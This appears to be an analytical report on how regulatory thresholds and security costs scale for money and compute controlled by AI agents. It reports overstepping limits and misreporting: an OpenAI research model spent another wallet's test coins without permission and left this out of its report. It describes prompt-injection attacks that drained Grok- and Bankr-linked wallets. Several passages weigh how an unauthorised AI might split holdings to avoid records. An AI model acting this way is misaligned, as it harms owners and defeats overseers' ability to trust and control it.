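The best-documented size thresholds are those for banks. Once a bank reaches $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises it and its debit-card fees are capped. Stricter requirements follow at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Banks say crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, risk systems and reporting, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026).

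The Fed plans to raise the top threshold to nearly $1 trillion and the threshold for some of the $100 billion requirements to about $150 billion. It can't change all of them, because Congress wrote some into law. In September 2026, Senator Katie Britt prepared a bill to index the thresholds (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*).

The thresholds affect how banks grow as well as how large they get. A bank just above a threshold pays the full cost of the new rules with little extra income to cover it. Reuters reports that mid-sized banks have put off mergers for this reason, and that banks with assets of $50 billion to $700 billion announced only 33 acquisitions in ten years. But a merger can also make a bank large enough to justify the added cost. ICLE, a policy group critical of these thresholds, argues that they have encouraged some banks to merge and spread the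 cost, and others to slow their growth or split up their operations.

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, companies that issue up to $10 billion of them can choose state supervision. Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act* explains that an issuer that passes $10 billion has 360 days to move to the federal system unless it gets a waiver.

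In April 2026 the Treasury proposed principles for judging whether a state's rules are close enough to the federal ones. The proposal does not address how the Treasury might respond if issuers arrange their operations to stay below $10 billion, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Treasury issues NPRM on state oversight of stablecoin issuers* (2026). An issuer could try this by dividing its coins between two companies, but it would work only if regulators did not combine the two totals.

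None of these thresholds applies to a customer. An AI with $20 billion in bank deposits or stablecoins would not have to follow the rules for banks or issuers. Those rules would affect it only through what its bank or issuer charged it or asked of it.

### Do owners stay below the thresholds?

The best evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. It originally imposed new duties on banks when their assets reached $10 billion and again at $50 billion, such as yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) examined how many banks were just above and just below each threshold.

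Before the Act, there were 109 banks with assets of $10 billion to $11 billion for every 100 with $9 billion to $10 billion. Afterwards, there were 42 for every 100. Banks did not cluster just below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules applied, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the change.

Alvero and colleagues used the size of this gap to estimate what the rules cost. A bank would shrink to avoid a rule only if shrinking cost less than complying. In their model, a bank whose most profitable size is k times the threshold loses this share of its profit by shrinking to the threshold:

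1 − (1 + ln k) / k

A bank whose ideal size is $10.5 billion in assets loses about 0.1 percent of its profit by staying at $10 billion. The loss is 0.4 percent if its ideal size is $11 billion and 1.5 percent if it is $12 billion. These losses are small because a smaller bank can pay less for its funding, which makes up for most of the business it gives up.

Banks that would otherwise have grown to as much as about $11 billion in assets appear to have stayed below the $10 billion line, which implies that the rules cost about 0.41 percent of profit. At $50 billion, the estimated cost rose by another 0.11 percent of profit. A $50 billion bank typically earned $800 million a year, so the two costs together came to $4.16 million a year, or less than a hundredth of a cent per dollar of assets.

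Even a cheap rule can hold back growth. For a bank at the $10 billion line, the rule costs 0.41 percent of profit, or about $660,000 a year. At the average return of 1.6 percent, the bank would recover that cost by growing just $41 million past the line. Banks gave up as much as $1 billion of growth because the last dollars they added earned much less than the average. An AI would do the same if it had only poor uses left for its money.

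Banks report much higher costs. One survey put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9 percent of profit and another at 1.8 percent. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win lighter rules, and they found almost no difference in expenses between banks above and below $10 billion. But their comparison leaves out costs such as holding more capital, and the banks with the most to lose may have stayed below that threshold.

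After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion, as would be expected if the method was measuring the cost of the rules.

The estimates are less informative about how costs grow far above a threshold. As a bank's assets rise fivefold, from $10 billion to $50 billion, the estimated cost rises about sixfold, an elasticity of about 1.15. But this figure depends on the assumption that the cost remains a fixed share of profit once a bank has crossed a threshold. The behaviour of banks near $10 billion can't show whether that is true for a bank with $40 billion. If the cost were instead a fixed sum, the elasticity between the thresholds would be zero.

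Other studies have found the same avoidance. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that listed companies also cluster below three thresholds for the value of their publicly traded shares, but only in years when rules apply at those values.

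Thresholds may even help the largest holders. When Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking industry with and without Dodd-Frank, banks above $50 billion had a larger market share under the Act, although it treated them most strictly. Medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the rules, and fewer new banks opened.

### Staying small on paper

French labour law provides a second test. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and give the government detailed information about its staff. In tax records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

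Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They allowed for both a fixed cost and a cost per worker, and found that the cost per worker mattered more. For a firm with 50 workers who each cost €50,000 a year, the burden is about €57,500. With 5,000 workers, it is €5.75 million. A firm that crosses this kind of threshold pays more for every worker from then on, so the threshold still matters however large the firm grows.

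They also estimated that the rules reduced French output by 3.4 percent, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Most of the loss in the first estimate comes from unemployment, because wages do not fall enough to offset the higher cost of labour.

Later research casts doubt on how many firms really stay small. When researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques counted employees from administrative records covering every worker in France, the peak at 49 disappeared. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* concludes that many firms report a smaller workforce than they have. The legal headcount is hard to calculate, so in practice the duties depend on the number a firm declares. Firms seem to risk little by declaring a false one.

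The peak still suggests that firms want to avoid the rules, but it is a poor guide to how much the rules cost. If firms lose almost nothing by lying, they may lie to avoid even an inexpensive duty. Banks have less opportunity to lie because supervisors examine their accounts.

How easily an AI could misreport its holdings depends on who else keeps a record of them. A bank knows the balance of each account it holds, and a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer has rented, but they may not know about accounts elsewhere. On a public blockchain, anyone can see how much a wallet holds, though not who controls it.

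### Compute thresholds count training runs

The main compute thresholds apply to the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer's computers perform to train a model. This total depends on how many chips the developer uses and for how long.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations to train a model | The company that puts the model on the EU market |
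| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer |
| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second | The developer, or the cluster's owner |
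| White House accord of September 2026 | "Frontier" models, with no number | Six companies that signed voluntarily |

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. Reaching 10^25 operations then takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for 290 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs about $14 million. Reaching 10^26 operations costs ten times as much.

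An AI could therefore cross the European training threshold by renting 10,000 chips for a month, and hold no chips afterwards. Another could control 100,000 chips, worth $3 billion at $30,000 each, and run existing models on them for years without crossing any training threshold.

Training thresholds also apply to smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an operation falls by 30 percent a year, the $14 million training run costs about $2.4 million after five years. The European Commission can change its threshold to keep up with technology. It can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model risky enough.

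The duties mostly concern safety. In Europe, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California requires developers to publish information about their models, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million for each violation.

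These costs are probably modest for a company that can afford to train such a model. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add about 4 percent to the cost of a 10^26 training run at the rents above, and far less to that of a run ten times larger. Compliance costs would rise in proportion to size only if new duties applied at a series of higher thresholds, as they do for banks, but these laws have no such series.

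The White House accord sets no numerical threshold. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check their controls. They also agreed to prevent their models from gaining unintended access to technical systems, however small. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method.

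### Rules about chips, customers and buildings

The rescinded 2023 order came closest to setting a threshold for compute holdings. It required owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example, and it counted only chips linked by fast connections in a single data centre. An owner with the same number of chips spread over ten cities would have stayed below it.

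Another approach is to check who is renting compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had not finalised the rule a year later, when the government rescinded the order behind its AI provisions. Cloud companies have their own reasons to check customers, including unpaid bills and unauthorised use of their machines.

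Unlike a size threshold, an identity check applies from the first hour of rented computing. The owner of an authorised agent has to pass it only once per supplier and can then keep renting more, so the burden does not grow with the amount rented. An AI with no owner to vouch for it may fail the check however much or little it tries to rent.

Other rules depend on how much electricity a site uses. Data centres in the EU must report their energy use each year if their computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. Fewer than 400 advanced chips would reach that threshold, if each needs about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. In Texas, a law passed in 2025 adds requirements for new users of 75 megawatts or more, enough for over 50,000 such chips. These rules apply to whoever runs the site, so an AI that rents a few hundred chips in someone else's data centre does not have to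 file such a report.

### Scrutiny without a fixed line

Local opposition to data centres has no size threshold. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres that American voters decided in ten states in November 2026. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

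The results show that an owner can comply with every national rule and still be unable to build a data centre. They don't mean that nearly every town would refuse one, because measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and towns that welcomed a data centre had no reason to vote.

How local opposition grows with size depends on what residents object to. If they care mostly about the total demand for power and water, ten small sites may provoke less opposition in each place than one huge site. But the owner needs permission from ten communities. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten agree is 11 percent. The owner can apply in more towns than it needs, but every application takes time and money.

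A refusal can cost far more than a reporting duty. Suppose a $1 billion site would earn 5 percent a year after all other costs, and a local vote delays it by two years. The owner loses $100 million, about 24 times the yearly cost that Alvero and colleagues estimated for a $50 billion bank. An owner that rents computing avoids the dispute but may pay more if new data centres become scarce.

### Which duties fall on the AI and which on its owner?

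Almost every duty described here falls on a person or a company. The bank reports a cash deposit, the investment manager publishes its positions, and the developer notifies the European Commission. An AI agent may prepare the paperwork, but it has no legal duty of its own. It is still directly affected when a bank delays its payment, an exchange freezes its account or a cloud provider switches off its servers.

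Officials often measure size at the level of the owner. A firm with 100 agents that each manage $2 million of shares controls $200 million in total and has to publish its positions, although each agent is far below the $100 million threshold. An agent that sees only its own account can't tell when its next purchase will push the firm over a threshold, so the firm has to track the total centrally. This adds a small fixed cost but saves each agent from tracking it separately.

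Dodd-Frank applied its size thresholds to the company at the top of a banking group, so a bank could not escape scrutiny by moving assets between its subsidiaries. But an AI that managed money for many unrelated owners could control $10 billion without any one client crossing the $100 million reporting threshold. If a single company ran the AI and made the investment decisions for all the clients, however, that company would have to report as their manager.

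If lawmakers created the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, the corporation itself could have these duties. Officials would then know whose holdings to measure, and the AI running the corporation could weigh the cost of crossing each threshold, much as a bank does now.

An AI acting without an owner's authority can't comply with reporting rules, because it has no legal identity under which to file a report. Staying below $10,000 or 10^25 operations does not make its position lawful. The thresholds still affect how likely it is to be noticed, since a larger transfer or data centre creates records that a smaller one does not. Dividing its holdings among more accounts and suppliers to avoid those records gives investigators more places to find it.

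## Which effect dominates for money that an AI controls?

For balances up to a few million dollars, security should cost an AI less per dollar as the balance grows, because the same controls can guard more money. Larger balances attract professional thieves and eventually states, so this saving probably stops. The evidence is better for small balances, because the best-known losses by AI agents all involve less than $500,000.

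### How an agent holds money

An agent can spend from a bank or card account by sending payment requests, which the bank can accept or refuse. It can also spend from a cryptocurrency wallet, where a secret number called a signing key authorises every transfer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the power to sign as a bearer asset, because anyone who has the key controls the money, much as with a banknote.

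The owner can let the agent sign its own payments, or have it propose payments that separate software checks and signs. This software applies a spending policy, which can include a list of approved recipients, limits on each payment and each day's total, and a rule about which payments need a person's approval. ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, scores the risk of each proposed transaction and blocks those that fail a set threshold, according to *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025). For large sums, the owner can also divide the signing power so that, for example, three of five people or machines must approve a transfer.

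The policy has to be enforced by code outside the model, because hidden instructions can change what the model tries to pay but not what that code allows. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards built around the model's inputs and outputs will prove inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure. The success rates for prompt injection support this argument. Even at 0.5 percent per attempt, the lowest rate that Dziemian and colleagues found, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the policy allows $2,000 a day and the owner notices within three days, the attacker can take at most $6,000, whether the wallet holds $50,000 or $50 million.

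### Stealing the key or persuading the agent

A thief who has the key can bypass the agent and its policy software by signing transfers directly. Some newer wallets prevent this by writing the policy into the blockchain account itself.

Strong encryption costs about the same whatever it protects, but the owner still relies on whoever made and sold the device that stores the key. In 2026, thieves exploited a flaw in how Coldcard devices generated keys and took about $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses, an average of $22,000 each. The flaw let them guess the recovery phrases, the sets of words that unlock a wallet, without touching the devices, according to Fortune (2026). In another case, customers of a reseller in Southeast Asia lost $86 million to $93 million from more than 300 Ledger wallets. Researchers took some of the devices apart and found an extra chip and antenna that sent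 the recovery phrases to the thief, as White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*.

An attacker can persuade the agent to pay without stealing its key. This only requires a way to put text in front of the agent, and the resulting payment carries a valid signature. Better key storage doesn't help prevent this, but a spending limit does.

An agent can also lose money on trades it intended to make. Anyone can see many blockchain transactions before they take effect, so a rival can buy just ahead of an agent's order, push up the price, and sell immediately after the order goes through. If the agent accepts prices up to 1 percent worse than the quote, the rival can cost it up to about 1 percent of the order. Once the order is large enough for the rival to recover its fees, that loss grows in proportion to the order's size.

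### Four losses by AI agents

The table lists four losses in order of size.

| Case | Estimated loss | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 | An outsider gained access to the agent's control panel |
| Wallet tied to Grok, May 2026 | $150,000 to $200,000, most of it returned | A payment bot obeyed another AI's public post |
| Bankr's customers, May 2026 | At least $170,000, possibly $440,000 or more | Disputed |
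| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $250,000 to $450,000 | The agent misunderstood its own balance |

AIXBT, an agent that analyses cryptocurrency markets, sent an attacker about 55 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from a wallet for model portfolios. Its developer said the core systems were unaffected. The developer blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, instead call it a command injection. If the developer is right, this was an ordinary login failure, and a spending limit would have helped only if the attacker could not change it from the same dashboard.

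The wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot, belonged to Bankr, a service that lets people trade by giving an AI plain-language instructions. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each account on the social network X that interacts with it, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI administered this one. An attacker widened the wallet's permissions by sending it a membership token, then posted a coded message. Grok translated the message into a payment instruction, and Bankr's bot carried it out.

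OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the loss at $150,000 to $200,000, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the lower end at $155,000. Bankr's developer said that 80 percent of the money came back, which leaves a net loss of $30,000 to $40,000. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software.

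Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 wallets belonging to Bankr's customers. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates the loss at $170,000 or more. The total is probably much higher, since some customers reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. The security firm SlowMist traced $440,000 to three addresses linked to the attacker, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). SlowMist's founder thought the attacker had again exploited the bot's trust in Grok. But one victim saw no sign that anyone had logged into his account, which could mean the attacker had stolen the keys. Bankr promised to repay all the victims.

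The AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave away all its holdings of one cryptocurrency by mistake, without anyone attacking it. Its owner had given it a wallet with $50,000 and let it do as it liked. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in its name and gave it 5 percent of the supply. The agent later crashed, and its new session had no record of that gift. When someone asked it for money, it bought about $300 worth of the tokens to send them. It saw 52 million tokens in the wallet, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent the full amount.

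The owner valued the tokens at about $450,000 (pashpashpash, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* (Rabbit, 2026) gives $250,000. A sale might have raised less than either figure, because selling 5 percent of a new token's supply at once would push down its price.

A $1,000 limit per payment would have stopped both the Lobstar Wilde and Grok transfers, and setting it up would cost no more for a wallet 100 times larger. All four losses involve cryptocurrency, where anyone can see a large transfer, so similar losses through bank accounts and payment cards may have gone unreported.

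### A theft that took three months to find

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model took cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet to finish a coding task. The task was to update a cryptocurrency trading program and run it on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins have no real value. The model needed some of those coins to pay fees, but OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

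After failing to get free test coins, the model wrote a program to check 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases. It chose an account with enough coins and spent them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's reasoning about the ethics, which concluded that the coins were "effectively abandoned". The model's final report did not mention where the coins came from.

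*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out about the theft 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The delay suggests that small sums get little attention, but the evidence is weak because the coins were worthless and their owner had no reason to watch them.

The case also shows that a small balance doesn't always protect a wallet. A thief looking for profit ignores a wallet that costs more to rob than it contains, but an agent that needs a few dollars to complete a task might take them from any wallet it can open, particularly if searching takes almost no effort.

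### What a billion dollars attracts

Large sums usually have professional protection, including several approvers for each transfer, but they also attract far stronger attackers. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes*, the attackers first targeted a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied Bybit's system for collecting several signatures for each transfer. *Kim Jong Un’s cyber bandits pull off £1.1bn crypto mega-heist* (Ward, 2026) describes how they inserted code that redirected a seemingly routine transfer, then restored the original code almost immediately.

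The record lasted until October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. Binance's preliminary account is that the thieves compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Binance found no evidence that anyone stole the signing keys. Most of the money left within 20 minutes, too quickly for people to intervene unless the system held back large withdrawals.

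The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts, although North Korea denies the Binance one. North Korean hackers accounted for 76 percent of break-ins at cryptocurrency services in 2025, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis (Infosecurity Magazine, *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*, 2025). They often get their own people hired as IT staff, which may take months and makes sense only if there is a lot to steal. Chainalysis counted 74 percent fewer known North Korean attacks in 2025, even though the total stolen was a record (PC Gamer, *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025*, 2026).

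An AI that employed no people would be safe from infiltrators on its own staff. It would still depend on suppliers, and Bybit's loss began with a supplier's developer.

Most of the money lost goes in a few large thefts. The five largest accounted for 88 percent of the $8.74 billion stolen in 2026 through the end of October, according to totals in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026). The other 320 averaged about $3.4 million. Thefts from individuals are much more common and much smaller. Chainalysis counted 158,000 in 2025, totaling $713 million, or about $4,500 each.

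These totals don't show whether large holders lose a greater share of their money. In 2025, thieves took about $2.7 billion from services and other large targets, 3.8 times as much as from individuals' wallets. The large targets lost a smaller share only if they held more than 3.8 times as much money. Bybit alone lost more than twice the individuals' total in one night, so a comparison based on a single year could easily give the wrong answer.

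### How the cost grows with the balance

The cost of limiting what an agent can lose depends more on how much it spends than on how much it owns. Suppose an agent spends $100,000 a year from a small wallet, which a person refills from a well-protected reserve. Each refill takes $20 of the person's time, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a thief empties the wallet. Larger refills save time but expose more money. If the wallet is half full on average, the yearly cost with refills of R dollars is

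20 × 100,000 / R + 0.1 × R / 2

The yearly cost is lowest, at about $630, with refills of about $6,300. An agent that spends $10 million a year should refill its wallet with about $63,000, at a yearly cost of about $6,300. Its spending is 100 times higher but its cost is only ten times higher, so the elasticity is 0.5. If a fuller wallet also attracts more thieves, so that the chance of theft rises in proportion to R, the elasticity is still below one, at two thirds.

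Extending the policy software to larger holdings costs even less, because most of its cost is fixed. The reserve is harder to protect cheaply, because a larger reserve justifies a stronger attack. If the owner has to match the attackers' effort, its costs grow in proportion to its holdings. An exchange also can't set tight limits on withdrawals, because its customers expect to withdraw large sums quickly. But an AI that rarely makes large payments could delay every transfer from its reserve by a week with little disruption.

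Irreversible payments raise costs for balances of every size. If a bank could recover half of all wrongful payments, expected losses would halve for both small and large balances, and the elasticity would stay the same. Recovery is sometimes possible with cryptocurrency too. Partners including the stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle helped freeze about $3 billion, nearly half of the money stolen from Binance.

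The table gives a judgement for an authorised AI that manages its own wallets. The boundaries are approximate.

| Balance | What matters most | Likely cost elasticity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | The fixed cost of basic controls | Well below 1 | Fairly high |
| $10,000 to $10 million | Limits and approvals that cover more money at little extra cost | About 0.5 to 0.8 | Moderate |
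| $10 million to $1 billion | Professional and state attackers | Around 1, possibly higher | Low |
| Above $1 billion | Attackers who may already be trying as hard as they can | Around 1 or lower | Very low |

The judgement for small balances assumes that the owner buys the controls. Many owners with $5,000 at stake will reasonably go without them, and their expected losses will then grow roughly in proportion to the balance. Between $10,000 and $10 million, the main uncertainty is how quickly attackers respond to a larger balance. Most of the 2026 thefts averaged $3.4 million, which suggests that skilled thieves are already active well below $10 million.

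Above $10 million, the evidence comes almost entirely from exchanges and other cryptocurrency services, which have thousands of customers and many employees. An AI with the same amount might give attackers far fewer ways to reach it. Custody and insurance fees for balances of different sizes would be a better test, because a custodian or insurer that underestimates the risk loses money.

An agent can avoid managing its own keys by leaving its money with an exchange, but then a balance of $10,000 becomes part of a pool large enough for a state to target. If thieves rob the exchange, it may absorb the loss. Binance had covered 95 percent of the money stolen from it, using its own resources and insurance funds, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026). It also suspended withdrawals after the theft, so an agent that needed its money that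 day would have had to wait.

Dividing $1 billion among 100 wallets of $10 million each would avoid the higher costs only if the wallets did not share weaknesses. The Coldcard thieves could rob thousands of addresses because the same flaw affected all the keys to those addresses, and Bankr's 14 customers all relied on one service. An owner would need different devices, suppliers and approvers for different wallets, which would bring back much of the cost. Regulators may also add the balances together when they apply reporting thresholds.

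For an AI without an owner's authority, security costs probably start to climb at a much smaller balance. It can't ask an issuer to freeze stolen coins or expect a bank to reverse a payment, and issuers and banks could use those same powers against it. It could avoid issuers' controls by holding bitcoin or ether instead of stablecoins, but the value of its holdings would rise and fall with the market. It would also need an exchange or a trading partner whenever it wanted ordinary currency, and many exchanges verify customers' identities.

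## Which effect dominates for compute and infrastructure that an AI controls?

For compute, the answer depends mostly on whose machines the AI uses. An owner pays less to protect each chip as a single campus grows, but saves little by adding separate sites. A customer who rents compute leaves most of the protection to the provider, which can also cut the customer off. An AI that uses machines without permission has to avoid notice, and the difficulty of doing so probably grows faster than the amount of compute it uses.

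Compute is also much harder to steal than money. A thief with the right key can move $1 billion of cryptocurrency within minutes. The same sum buys about 33,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 chips in a rack that weighs more than a tonne, so a thief would have to carry off about 460 of these racks.

An intruder can instead take over the machines remotely, but the loss depends on how long the takeover lasts. If the intruder uses a tenth of the owner's capacity for a week, the owner loses about 0.2 percent of the year's computing and still has the chips. But a data centre is easy to find, and anyone who controls its electricity or network connection can switch it off.

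### Fences, guards and one large campus

A square site with sides of 500 metres covers 25 hectares and needs 2 kilometres of fence. Doubling the sides quadruples the area but only doubles the fence, so fence length grows as the square root of area, an elasticity of 0.5. Four separate 25-hectare sites, however, need four times as much fence as one. Packing more chips into existing buildings requires no extra fence.

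Guarding a large site also costs less relative to its size, because even a small site needs somebody on duty at all times. Heslin and Lawrence (2019), in *Physical security*, report that 94 percent of the data centres in a 2017 survey had guards around the clock. One operator they interviewed generally had two on duty at each site. An expert quoted in KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) estimated that keeping one person on shift all year takes four employees. The table assumes two guards per site and $60,000 a year for each employee.

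| Arrangement of 100 hectares | Fence | Smallest guard force, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 4 km | $480,000 |
| Four sites | 8 km | $1.9 million |
| 100 sites | 40 km | $48 million |

A large site usually needs more than two guards, so the real saving is smaller. KPMG found that the cost rises in steps with the number of security posts. A larger standalone site may not cost much less per megawatt to secure, because it often needs more entrances, a longer perimeter and more cameras. Savings are clearer on campuses, where several buildings share gatehouses, patrols and a control room.

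At American nuclear plants, a high security minimum costs small sites more relative to their size. Federal rules required at least 26 security staff and a supervisor on site at all times, at an estimated $7.4 million a year, according to American Action Forum's *Security Regulations Pose Economic Challenge for SMRs*. That is $7,400 per megawatt for a 1,000-megawatt plant and $148,000 per megawatt for a 50-megawatt one. Cipiti, Le Blanc and Hatch (2024) warned in *Securing the advanced reactor fleet* that similar protection could make small reactors too expensive to run. Some former officials and industry insiders want data centres to move closer to nuclear standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Small data centres would find those standards hardest to afford.

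For now, physical security is a small part of the cost of compute. In eight of the nine countries KPMG compared, security for a 30-megawatt site costs an average of $0.6 million to $1.3 million a year, or $20,000 to $43,000 per megawatt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the full yearly cost of a large AI data centre, including the chips, at $8.5 million per megawatt. Security would then be about 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the total. KPMG's figures are for ordinary cloud sites, and an AI site with more valuable equipment may need more protection.

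Security starts as such a small share of the cost that even an elasticity above 1 would matter only after a lot of growth. If security takes 0.5 percent of the cost at 30 megawatts and has an elasticity of 1.3, it takes about 1.4 percent at 1,000 megawatts and 5.7 percent at 100,000 megawatts.

Operators' budgets show a less clear pattern. Four of the operators Heslin and Lawrence interviewed had revenue below $500 million and spent 5 to 8 percent of their operating budgets on physical security. One with revenue above $1 billion spent 20 percent. Larger companies may attract more threats, but one company is weak evidence. Another operator spent 30 percent, probably because it had just started up and was already paying for a full set of guards and barriers.

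### Threats from outside the fence

Ordinary criminals have rarely caused data centres much trouble. By 2019, the Uptime Institute, which published Heslin and Lawrence's study, had collected incident reports for nearly 20 years without recording any malicious outages. In the best-known theft, criminals took about 600 bitcoin servers in Iceland.

States are a greater danger to large sites than to small ones. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and some services were still disrupted more than a month later. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of targets and appeared to threaten Stargate UAE, a joint venture worth more than $30 billion. A small data centre would be much less likely to appear on such a list.

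Owners can do little about this threat themselves. Insurance usually excludes war, and in the United States only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down drones. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) notes that very few drone incidents at data centres have become public, so nobody can reliably estimate how the risk grows with size.

Dividing the compute among several sites limits the damage from one strike. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt campus holds $30 billion of equipment and costs $10 million a year to guard. Splitting it into 33 sites that each cost $1 million a year to guard raises the yearly cost to $33 million. If a strike destroys one site, the loss is about $0.9 billion instead of $30 billion. The extra $23 million a year is worth spending if the yearly chance of a strike is above about 0.08 percent.

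But the owner would need 33 power connections and 33 sets of local permissions, and one large job across all the chips would run more slowly. An attacker with enough drones could also hit several sites, as the March strikes did.

Every site depends on equipment outside its fence. Data centres draw power from the local grid and typically have backup generators, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. An attack on a substation or water system can still disrupt them, and Bloomberg Government reports that some owners are building their own substations. A substation is a large fixed cost, which favours large sites. Sites that share a grid or a supplier can fail together, however well the owner secures each perimeter.

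The cost elasticity of security is probably between 0.5 and 0.8 for an owner that expands one campus, and close to 1 for an owner that adds standalone sites. It may rise above 1 for a site valuable enough to become a military target, although the evidence is a handful of strikes in one war.

### Who protects rented compute?

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the cloud provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers, while customers look after their own operating systems, applications and firewall settings. AWS's *Shared responsibility* adds that customers also manage their data and access permissions. An AI agent that rents compute therefore doesn't need to guard the buildings or hardware, but an attacker can still compromise it with a stolen password or a planted instruction.

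The customer pays for the provider's share of security through the hourly price, so that part grows in proportion to use. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, and one cent of that pays for physical security. The customer also spends $200,000 a year on its own security settings and checks, however many chips it rents. With 100 chips rented year-round, security costs about $209,000 a year, or 12 percent of the rent. With 10,000 chips, it costs about $1.1 million, or 0.6 percent. Between these two sizes, the elasticity of security costs with respect to the number of chips is about 0.36.

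The saving depends on copying one set-up to every machine. If each group of chips does a different job with different permissions, the customer's own costs rise too. The elasticity also moves towards 1 as fixed costs become a smaller share of the total, and is already about 0.8 at 10,000 chips.

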